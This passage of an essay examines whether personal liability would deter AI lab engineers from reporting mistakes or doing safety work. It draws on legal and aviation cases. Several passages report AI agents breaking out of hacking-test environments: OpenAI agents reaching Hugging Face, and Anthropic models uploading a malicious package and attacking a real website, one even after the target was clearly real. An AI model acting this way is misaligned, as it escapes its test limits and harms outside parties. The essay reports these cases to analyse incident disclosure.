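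Even charges of deceit can fail when it is unclear what the accused knew. Mark Forkner was chief technical pilot on Boeing's 737 MAX, whose flight-control software, MCAS, played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. His job included telling the aviation regulator what pilots would need to learn about the new plane. According to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he discovered in November 2016 that Boeing had made an important change to MCAS and withheld this, which kept the software out of a key report and pilots' manuals.

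Prosecutors had a message in which Forkner told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The admission helped the prosecution, but the word "unknowingly" helped the defense just as much. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him (Koenig, *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA*). Forkner had not designed MCAS or decided how much power it should have over the plane. He was also the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, according to Flying, although the company had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement.

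### Supervisors accused of carelessness

The Deepwater Horizon case shows what happens when prosecutors try to punish a technical mistake. In April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 men and causing the worst offshore oil spill in American history. Prosecutors said that BP's two supervisors on the rig, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, had misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed when oil and gas were already leaking into it.

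The pair faced 22 manslaughter counts each. Courts threw out half because those counts rested on an old law about deaths caused by people who operate a ship, and the two men supervised the well, not the vessel. The Justice Department dropped the rest after deciding it could not prove a "wanton or reckless disregard for human life", according to Bloomberg's *Deepwater Horizon Well Site Leader Pleads Guilty* (2015). That left one misdemeanour charge of negligent pollution. Vidrine pleaded guilty in return for 10 months' probation, community service and $50,000 in restitution. Kaluza went to trial and was acquitted in under two hours, Insurance Journal (2016) reports.

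The evidence explains why jurors hesitated. Witnesses said that the pressure readings had troubled Vidrine but that he accepted other people's explanations for them. Kaluza had not been on duty when the final decisions were made. His lawyer listed several safety devices that were not working that night, including one that had not been maintained for four years, and said that any of them could have saved the rig. The prosecutor answered, correctly as a matter of law, that an accident can have more than one cause and that other people's negligence did not excuse Kaluza's, but this did not persuade the jury.

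An AI lab could produce a very similar case. In June 2026, OpenAI's responders saw an alert about its hacking tests and advised that there was no need to stop. About two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. The responders too had a warning with an innocent explanation and were working with protections that other people had designed.

The civil case against Timothy Brown, the security chief at the software company SolarWinds, fell between carelessness and deceit. After Russian state-sponsored hackers got into the company's software, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued both SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, alleging that they had told investors only about hypothetical risks while knowing of specific weaknesses. It was the first time the SEC had sued a computer security executive over a cybersecurity matter, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial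 SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit*.

The Record reports that a judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, finding that the charges relied on "hindsight and speculation". The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025 and cannot sue again on the same claims. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as discretionary. Brown had been a defendant for two years, and no court found that he had done anything wrong.

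| Person | Job | Main accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Volkswagen engineer | Cheating emissions tests | 40 months in prison, $200,000 fine |
| Joe Sullivan | Uber security chief | Hiding a data breach | Three years' probation |
| Mark Forkner | Boeing technical pilot | Misleading a regulator | Acquitted |
| Timothy Brown | SolarWinds security chief | Misleading investors | SEC dropped the case |
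| Donald Vidrine | BP rig supervisor | Careless reading of a test | Guilty plea, 10 months' probation |
| Robert Kaluza | BP rig supervisor | Careless reading of a test | Acquitted |
| Carlos Abarca | TSB technology chief | Careless supervision of a contractor | £81,620 fine |

These are prominent cases, not a random sample, so they can't show how often prosecutors succeed. But in both fraud cases that ended in prison or probation, the people sentenced knew that what they told the authorities was false. The two penalties for carelessness were much lighter, and Abarca's came from a regulator that had already assigned him a duty in writing. An engineer who is honest about a mistake therefore has little to fear from the criminal law as prosecutors have used it so far. Engineers may still doubt this, especially after Brown spent two years as a defendant.

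### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, the blame may fall on the person nearest the controls, even if that person had little power over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs some of the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", as EPIC quotes the idea.

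On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up too late. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the carmaker's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones.

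An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber. The following year a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years' probation.

Vasquez's job was to watch the road, and the investigators named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash. But they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its failure to guard against people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Punishing Vasquez gave other test drivers a reason to put their phones away, but it didn't give anyone a reason to put a second person back in the car. Uber did that only when it resumed testing under heavy public scrutiny.

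AI labs are creating more jobs like the test driver's. An engineer who approves code written by an AI model may be the only person named on the change. According to a lawsuit against OpenAI, a reviewer restored an alleged stalker's account after an automated system had deactivated it. In each job, a person supervises a system that others designed, at a pace others set, and the record of that person's decision is strong evidence against them.

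### Deciders and people who are easy to find

If Elish is right, blame will tend to fall on the lowest-ranking people who can conveniently be blamed. The BP case supports this. According to Justice Department documents, BP admitted in its guilty plea that its two supervisors on the rig had negligently caused the deaths. The company paid $4 billion, and prosecutors charged nobody in the chain of command on shore. BP had good reason to settle whatever the plea said about individuals, so the wording doesn't prove that it sacrificed the supervisors. But a company negotiating with prosecutors loses little by agreeing that two employees at that level were at fault.

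Volkswagen's history is more mixed. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers of fraud over the emissions software. The former head of diesel engine development got four and a half years in prison, and the former head of drive electronics got two years and seven months. The highest-ranking of the four, a former member of the brand's development board, got a suspended sentence of one year and three months, the shortest of the four (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). The case against Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive at the time, had stalled because of his health. He denies responsibility.

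Engineers at the trial said they had warned their superiors, while executives said they hadn't understood that the scheme was fraud, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. Rank may not explain the lighter sentence, because judges also weigh what each defendant did and knew. Rupert Stadler, who had run Volkswagen's Audi brand, was also punished, receiving a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine in 2023.

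Prosecutors find it harder to prove knowledge against a chief executive than against an engineer. The engineer who calibrates the software plainly knows what it does, but the executive may have seen only one slide in a long presentation, or heard a summary that left out the worst part. A law that punishes only knowing misconduct therefore protects careless engineers, which is good for candour, but it protects distant executives even more and gives them a reason not to ask questions.

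Rules that assign responsibility by authority remove that advantage. Park could not escape liability by delegating the warehouse, and Abarca was responsible for the contractor because outsourcing was his area. The New England bankers' creditors did not need to read the bankers' letters. Plaintiffs in American civil suits over AI have also targeted senior people so far, naming founders, but they still have to prove what each founder did.

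At a frontier lab, the records would lead investigators to junior staff unless the law or the company had named someone more senior beforehand. The monitoring system would show who was on call on June 27 and what they advised. Investigators would find it much harder to learn who decided to run the hacking tests with some safeguards off and without an alarm that could have caught the agents, because a decision like that can emerge from several meetings over several weeks without being attributed to any one person.

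## Would engineers report less and write less down?

Suppose an engineer finds that they accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet overnight. The model inside never used the connection, and nobody else knows about it. Reporting the mistake would let the lab check its other environments for the same fault before a more capable model finds one, but the engineer would have to admit to making it. If the engineer just closes the connection, the lab won't know to check.

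Aviation safety specialists have relied for decades on people reporting their own mistakes. GAIN Working Group E, an international panel of these specialists, cites an estimate that for every fatal accident there may be several hundred unreported incidents that could have revealed the underlying problem in time to prevent it.

### How a lawsuit uses records

In discovery, the stage after an American lawsuit survives the early motions, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. Those documents include emails, chat messages, test logs and drafts. A message such as "I forgot to check the connection" can become evidence against both the engineer and the employer. *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, a guide for companies by the law firm Morrison Foerster, warns that plaintiffs and regulators seize on candid remarks and take them out of context.

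Legal privilege keeps some documents out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and a related rule covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so a witness still has to say whether the environment was connected.

Routine safety work seldom qualifies for legal privilege. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, describe how the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to withhold its 2013 and 2014 technology audits after a data breach. A court rejected the privilege claim because the audits were a normal part of running the business, even though Premera had put lawyers in charge of them. A lab that asked its lawyers to supervise all its pre-release testing would probably have its claim rejected too.

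Privilege also protects the company better than its staff. When a company's lawyers interview an engineer after an accident, the privilege normally belongs to the company, which can later give the engineer's account to prosecutors in the hope of lenient treatment. The lawyers usually explain this at the start of the interview, so an engineer who could also be a defendant has good reason to say as little as possible.

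### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a United Airlines incident that October had foreshadowed the crash, but United shared the warning only inside the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme the following May. In April 1976 it and NASA created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system but can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, so pilots can admit a mistake without reporting it to the agency that would punish them.

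The FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who file these reports. It can still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or a suspension if the violation was unintentional, the pilot has no other violation in the past five years, and the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. NASA's staff remove everything that could identify the pilot, return the part of the form with the pilot's name on it as proof of reporting, and destroy the original.

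At first NASA received about 400 reports a month from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. By 2023 it received 8,841 a month, and it now generally receives more than 10,000, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. This growth doesn't measure the effect of immunity, because there are no earlier national figures to compare it with and air travel has grown too. The reports do lead to repairs. After one about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

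### Denmark's law of 2001

Denmark offers better evidence, because protection there weakened and then became much stronger. In 1997 the country's freedom of information law forced the aviation regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the regulator's directors.

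The Danish parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) explains that reporting became compulsory, that the authorities may not disclose reports, and that prosecutors may not use a report against the person who filed it. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), people who report within 72 hours get immunity unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Breaking a reporter's confidentiality is an offence.

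Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year of a law that gave immunity for reporting and made failing to report an offence, compared with 15 the year before. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the new system also collected many kinds of event that controllers hadn't reported before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together, which both totals include, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75 percent. Because the law introduced immunity and the penalty together, nobody can say how much of the rise came from immunity.

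The fall in 1998 is easier to interpret, because the main change was that reports were no longer secret. Reports also fell in the Netherlands after a prosecution. In 1998 a Delta airliner abandoned its take-off from Amsterdam when the pilots saw a tug pulling another aircraft across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, still blamed the case for a 50 percent drop in reports, according to the journalist Julian Moxon. The safety researchers Dekker and Laursen describe similar falls in other confidential systems when court proceedings threatened to expose the people who had reported.

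The Danish reports seem to have made flying safer. They showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator began a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and cases peaked at 52 in 2003 and fell to nine in 2006. Reports of all kinds averaged about 3,700 a year over this period, close to the 2002 figure, so the fall probably wasn't just because pilots reported less.

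These schemes are examples of just culture, a policy of punishing recklessness and concealment but not honest error. GAIN Working Group E regards someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk as reckless and deserving of punishment. Someone who should have noticed a risk but didn't is negligent. A just culture would not punish them, but negligence law would make them pay damages.

Liability limited to gross negligence would conflict with just culture much less. EU aviation rules protect staff who report an incident from reprisals by their employer unless they acted wilfully or with gross negligence, according to *Just culture*, guidance from Finland's transport agency, Traficom.

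None of these protections stops passengers from suing after a crash. NASA destroys the original report, but an AI lab keeps its copy, which puts an engineer who reports a near miss at risk later. If another test environment leaks the following year, a plaintiff can use the first report to show that staff knew about the problem.

### The nurse who reported her mistake

Hospitals also ask staff to report their own errors. In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Nashville, Tennessee, gave a patient, Charlene Murphey, a muscle-paralysing drug instead of a sedative, after overriding a safeguard on the electronic medicine cabinet and missing several warnings. Murphey died. Vaught reported the mistake promptly, as the hospital required, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later, according to Dekeseredy, Haggerty and Sedney (2024), in *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels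 safe*. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

In *Statement in Response to the Conviction of Nurse RaDonda Vaught*, Begley (2022) spoke for American hospitals' nursing leaders and predicted "a chilling effect on the culture of safety". Nurses told Fortune (2022) that colleagues would be much less likely to report errors or even near misses. The aviation schemes might not have protected Vaught, though, because they exclude accidents and, in Denmark, gross negligence. Her case frightened nurses partly because they recognised her shortcuts as ones they took every day.

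Dekeseredy and colleagues interviewed eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the verdict. All of them thought the publicity might discourage timely reporting. Some stopped accepting doctors' spoken orders and waited for written ones, even when this delayed care. With only eight volunteers, the study can't show how common these reactions were.

Larger surveys show that many hospital staff were already afraid. In a Washington State survey held after an earlier fatal drug error, about half of the nurses thought a mistake would be held against them, and nearly a third hesitated to report one. In a 2024 American survey of 284,036 hospital staff, only 64 percent said leaders treated people fairly after mistakes, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*. Hospitals volunteered their data, and AHRQ's *SOPS Hospital Database* cautions that the sample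 doesn't represent all American hospitals.

Nurses fear other consequences besides lawsuits. *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses* surveyed 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, and found that 56 percent feared malpractice suits, 62 percent thought that reporting an error could cost them their professional registration, and 52 percent would rather not report one because of how their manager might react. A licensing board for AI engineers could therefore discourage reports at least as much as the courts.

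Some underreporting has nothing to do with fear. *Patient Safety Culture*, another survey, found that 82 percent of nurses had reported no incident in the previous year. Some didn't know the reporting system existed, while others found the form too long or thought a mistake wasn't worth reporting if it didn't harm the patient.

Nobody seems to have measured whether reports fell after Vaught's conviction. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 review, found no study that tracked how often staff reported incidents after seeing how their organisation responded to one. The aviation figures are therefore better evidence than anything from hospitals. In 2024, without waiting for such evidence, Kentucky became the first state to give healthcare workers immunity from prosecution for unintentional errors.

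### How lawyers changed breach reports

The closest evidence from software concerns what companies write down after hackers break in. The company usually hires a lawyer, who then hires the investigators so that legal privilege will cover their work. Between 2020 and 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others about this practice. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

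Court rulings caused much of this. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. One lawyer said that about 75 percent of cases produced a written report before the ruling and at most 25 percent did afterward. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, later rulings have made these documents even harder to protect from disclosure. The firm advises companies to control who receives updates on an investigation and how.

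When investigators do write a report, lawyers shape it. One lawyer's guidelines were "no adjectives, no adverbs". An investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who didn't want the report to say that a particular server was vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations, because if an investigator suggests nine improvements and the client makes only three, the other six could become evidence of carelessness after another breach.

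Investigators thought companies learned less as a result. Without a written report, technical staff had nothing to show managers when asking for money, and nobody could check a year later whether the company had fixed the problems. Many lawyers believed spoken advice was enough, although some disagreed. The companies with the worst security were the least likely to have anything in writing. Interviews can't establish how common these practices are, or how many later breaches a written report would have prevented.

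Preventive work suffered less. Lawyers toned down alarming security assessments, but most interviewees thought companies still carried out the assessments, because preventing a breach mattered more than avoiding an awkward document.

The lawyers in this study were mainly protecting companies, so personal liability would give engineers their own reason to stay silent in addition to the company's. It might have little effect on formal reports, which lawyers already control, but it could have more effect on the messages engineers send one another while they work, which lawyers don't see beforehand.

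### Child safety research at Meta

Researchers at Meta have accused the company's lawyers of interfering with research before any particular accident had happened. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former employees had given Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality products. They said that after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021, lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research on sensitive subjects such as children's safety. According to the documents, lawyers advised researchers to involve them so that legal privilege would apply, and to avoid words such as "illegal".

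Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, described interviewing a German family in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. Sattizahn alleged that a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and the written record of what the teenager had said.

Meta replied that its critics had stitched together a few examples to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety. That reasonably answers the charge that Meta stopped studying the subject, but it doesn't settle whether lawyers weakened the reported findings.

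Attorney-client privilege may not protect such advice. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., hearing the city's separate lawsuit over teenagers' mental health, ruled that privilege did not cover some of the advice Meta's lawyers gave its researchers, citing an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said that the advice was routine and that nobody had deleted any findings.

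### Three ways a lab's records could change

| Effect on records | Example from elsewhere | What it might look like at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| More paper with less content | Nurses who keep excessively detailed notes | A long test report that never says whether the model is safe |
| Fewer frank records | Investigators who explain a breach only by phone | An engineer who mentions a wrong network setting only in a call |
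| Better records | Companies with good security that ask for a full breach report | A test plan that records which tests staff skipped, why, and who agreed |

The last row gives some reason for hope. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal risk of responsible AI developers. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's liability and make the company easier to insure. Makers of aircraft software must document their work throughout development so that regulators can trace and audit it, and Kierans and colleagues say this has helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. Monroy similarly advises companies that use autonomous AI to document their risk controls before a jury asks about them.

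Engineers have a good legal reason to keep records, because notes made at the time are usually more convincing than memories years later. But a record protects people only if they acted on the risks it describes; otherwise it proves that they knew about them. Formal records can also hide problems. Kierans and colleagues cite a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts continued beneath formal compliance.

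Whether personal liability discourages someone from writing something down depends largely on whose mistake the record describes. An evaluator who emails a manager to ask for two more weeks of testing creates evidence that protects the evaluator and could be used against the manager. Personal liability would encourage that email, although the manager might start asking people to raise concerns in person. An engineer who writes "I left the connection open" mainly creates evidence against themselves, and personal liability would discourage that message. A lab could therefore end up with more written objections and fewer admissions. Objections are useful, but when only one person knows about a fault, the lab depends on that person to admit it.

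### What Anthropic wrote about its own failures

In 2026, AI labs published unusually detailed accounts of their own failures. In late July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had got into real systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

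In a later assessment, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned and released a transcript for others to study. It also described an experiment that made Mythos 5 look worse. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked. Anthropic added in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had found other misconfigured test environments, which models had also exploited, though without breaking into anything outside.

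If the authors had faced personal claims, they would probably still have described the models' bad behaviour, because doing so incriminates no particular employee and draws attention away from whoever set up the test.

Personal liability would have posed a greater risk to the explanation of the cause. A misunderstanding between two companies can usually be traced to a few people, any of whom might have checked the connection. If their savings had been at stake, staff at each company would have had reason to blame the other company or to agree on vaguer wording.

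The other misconfigurations would have been the easiest to leave out. No outside victim could have complained about them, and admitting them helps a future plaintiff prove that the company knew about this kind of fault. They are also the closest equivalent to a pilot's near miss, and other labs could use them to check their own environments.

Anthropic also described a new system that detects when a model tries to escape a test, blocks the action and alerts a person. Engineers could probably write about this system more freely, because American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless.

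All of this is a guess about what people would have done, and Anthropic chose what went into the published accounts. Engineers' internal messages may identify who set up each test and who was supposed to check it. A lawsuit could expose those messages, so personal liability would probably affect what engineers write to one another more than what Anthropic publishes.

### Losing a job for speaking up

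An engineer who raises a concern may fear dismissal more than a lawsuit. In June 2026 Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, sued it and its parent company, SpaceX, in California. Kim alleges that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his attempts to introduce safety measures for the chatbot Grok. He says Ba abruptly dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately commented, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

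California protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public agency about something they reasonably believe is illegal. That may be why Kim alleges in the complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". This general law doesn't cover a warning about a release that is dangerous but legal.

California's 2025 frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives more protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public even if the lab has broken no law, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. An evaluator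 worried about how a chatbot talks to suicidal teenagers would usually have to rely on the older law.

These laws protect an engineer from retaliation by an employer, but not from a lawsuit by someone injured by the engineer's own mistake. An evaluator who reports a colleague for illegally skipping a test may therefore have more legal protection than the colleague would for admitting it.

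## Would it slow useful work or drive people away?

An engineer who fears a lawsuit might write vaguer memos, quit, or turn the job down in the first place. They might also stay but drop the riskier project, or the lab might give that project to a contractor or to staff in another country. Critics of personal liability tend to treat these effects as one, but the evidence for them is very uneven, because economists can count resignations but not projects that nobody starts.

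### The Kangmei resignations

Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a Chinese drug company, overstated its cash by $4.3 billion. On November 12, 2021, a court in Guangzhou ordered it to pay 2.46 billion yuan, about $385 million, to 55,326 investors, according to Mak and Loo (2021). The court also made each of Kangmei's five independent directors, board members who don't help run the company, jointly liable for 5 to 10 percent of the total. Each could owe between 123 million and 246 million yuan for a post that paid less than 200,000 yuan a year, according to Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021). The independent directors were held liable for failing to catch a fraud that other people had planned, which makes them a reasonable comparison for an AI evaluator who misses a dangerous flaw.

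Chinese newspapers soon reported a wave of resignations. Shine's *High liability vs low benefit* counted more than 30 in the two weeks after the judgment, nearly as many as in all of October. In Jiang and Liang's *问症中国独董20年* (2021), an accounting professor said that colleagues were now unwilling or afraid to take board seats.

Li, Zhang and Shi (2022), in *中国特色证券特别代表人诉讼的溢出效应*, checked this more carefully by separating directors who had to leave, because they had reached the six-year limit or taken a government post, from those who chose to. They also counted the votes in which independent directors declined to approve a proposal.

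| | After the judgment | Same period a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary resignations, one month | 64 | 43 |
| Compulsory resignations, one month | 18 | 11 |
| Votes against, four and a half months | 31 | 7 |
| "Unable to express an opinion" | 29 | 0 |
| Other votes short of approval | 16 | 11 |

Voluntary resignations rose by 49 percent, but compulsory ones, which the judgment could hardly have caused, rose by 64 percent. Chance alone would often make two such months differ by about ten resignations, so a difference of 21 is suggestive but not conclusive. China also had more than 4,000 listed companies, most with about three independent directors, so only about half a percent of independent directors chose to leave that month.

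The pattern of departures is better evidence than the total. Directors were more likely to leave by choice if regulators had often penalised the company in the past year, if the stock exchange had often questioned it, or if its internal controls were weak. None of these predicted compulsory departures. Directors may leave troubled companies in any year, so this pattern doesn't prove that the judgment caused the departures.

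India provides a larger test. A law in force from April 2014 made independent directors personally liable for company misconduct that they knew about or had not been diligent enough to notice, and barred companies from indemnifying them. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021) found that the share of independent directors leaving each year rose from 10.2 to 13.9 percent when the law took effect, then fell to 8.6 percent the year after. Turnover among company insiders, whose liability had not changed, did not rise significantly. India changed other board rules that year, but Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen tested for these and concluded that they didn't explain the result.

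Personal liability seems to drive some people away, but in India the effect was about four extra departures per hundred directors, concentrated in one year. Many of those who left gave up all their board seats, and fewer later returned than in the past.

### Would able people refuse safety jobs?

Who leaves may matter more than how many leave. After India's law, academics and directors with degrees in accounting, finance or law, the people best able to spot a false account, became more likely to go. Directors who often missed meetings also left, which presumably helped, and those who stayed attended more. Judging by share prices, investors thought the changes had cost companies about 1.2 percent of their value. By contrast, *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2024) found that US companies recruited better independent directors after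 a 1999 court ruling made shareholder lawsuits harder to bring.

An evaluator at an AI lab has a similar job, checking other people's work in limited time and relying on what they disclose. A plaintiff would find evaluators and approvers more easily than the people who trained the model, because their reports and sign-offs carry names and dates. A capable engineer could avoid this exposure by working on the model's coding instead. If labs resembled Chinese companies, the labs with the worst safety records would lose the most evaluators.

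According to Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, a director's post is worth having only if the pay exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. China's 2020 securities law raised the penalties 17-fold, so the highest chance of punishment a director could sensibly accept fell to a seventeenth of its previous level. At Kangmei, a one-in-615 chance of owing 123 million yuan would have cancelled out a year's fee of 200,000 yuan. Beneish and colleagues found that resignations under the new law were concentrated in companies where false accounts were more likely and directors' pay was lower.

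The same calculation is much less alarming for AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator has $4 million in savings and a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing all of it. The average loss is $4,000 a year. A lab could easily add that to the salary, although most people would want more to risk ruin. If the lab covers the damages, as California usually requires, the evaluator is left with only the burden of the lawsuit itself. An evaluator who quits also loses a full-time job, while a professor who leaves a board loses only a sideline. The figures for directors may therefore exaggerate how many evaluators would resign. They are a better guide to recruitment, because an engineer choosing between two offers gives up little by avoiding the riskier one.

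Hiring at AI labs in 2025 and 2026 can't show whether personal liability would drive people away, because plaintiffs have so far named only founders as individual defendants, and there has been no verdict against an evaluator. Applicants may still see a warning in the two years that SolarWinds' security chief spent as a defendant. But some safety staff, such as Jan Leike at OpenAI, leave because nobody listens to them. If personal liability made managers take evaluators more seriously, it could attract some of the people it might otherwise deter.

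### Tornado Cash and the projects nobody starts

Tornado Cash is a program that mixes users' cryptocurrency so outsiders can't trace who paid whom. Some users want privacy, and others, including North Korean hackers, have used it to launder stolen money. In August 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged one of its developers, Roman Storm. On August 6, 2025, a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and evade sanctions, according to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025). The judge set a retrial on those charges for April 26, 2027, but had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

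Prosecutors charged Storm with conspiracy, so a developer who was merely careless would not have committed these crimes, but many developers still felt threatened. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) reports that the DeFi Education Fund, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, told the court that upholding the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code other people misuse. A fellow developer raised his donation to Storm to $500,000, according to a headline on Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. In February 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to protect people who write code from prosecution. The Justice Department had already softened its position soon after the verdict, when one of its officials said that "developers of neutral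 tools, with no criminal intent" should not be held responsible for other people's misuse, according to Foley & Lardner's *Tornado Cash and the Legality of Mixers*.

This shows that developers were angry and organised, but not that they stopped building things. People who give up a project out of fear seldom announce it, while campaigners have reason to stress the danger. Counting new privacy tools before and after the indictment would be a better test, but the results would be hard to interpret because the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 and lifted them in March 2025, and cryptocurrency prices swung widely over the same years.

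The broader claim that liability stops innovation is also hard to test. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, argues that software has driven American growth for two decades while its makers rarely faced injury lawsuits. He warns that wider liability could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt", though he doubts that AI should keep software's protection from such lawsuits. But software is also unusually cheap to copy and sell, and the makers of drugs and aircraft have kept inventing under much heavier liability. Ball is also discussing companies, and an engineer who faces personal ruin might be more cautious than a company that can spread its losses.

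If staff at AI labs did become cautious, they might drop the wrong projects. Like doctors who avoid risky patients, they would have most reason to avoid work whose harm is easy to trace, such as a chatbot for people in crisis. If a user dies, the family can point to the conversation that came before. People harmed by work that makes every model slightly more dangerous are much less likely to be able to identify the engineer responsible and sue.

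### Developers without an employer

Storm's position is more like an independent AI developer's than an OpenAI employee's. Many developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Once a model is out, its developer can't recall it, monitor its use or stop someone from training away its safeguards. A court therefore couldn't blame the developer for not monitoring users, but it could ask whether publishing the model in that form was careless. The developer would have a good defense if the harm came from someone else's changes.

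People working alone would have to pay for their own legal defence even if they won, because California's duty to cover legal costs applies to employers. Most have too little money to attract a damages suit, but prosecutors and regulators don't depend on collecting damages. The same problem could affect independent safety researchers, who publish ways of getting past a model's safeguards so that its maker will fix the weaknesses. If a criminal used one of those methods, the independent researcher wouldn't have the company lawyers that a lab's own researcher would.

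Ball notes that the European Union's new software liability rules leave out open-source software. Such an exemption would remove most of this risk for hobbyists, but it could also protect a large company that releases a dangerous model for anyone to download. Labs disagree about how serious that danger is. In July 2026 Anthropic did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, according to Willison (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that such models could be used in cyberattacks and biological attacks, but said the company had never advocated banning them.

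### Work that moves elsewhere

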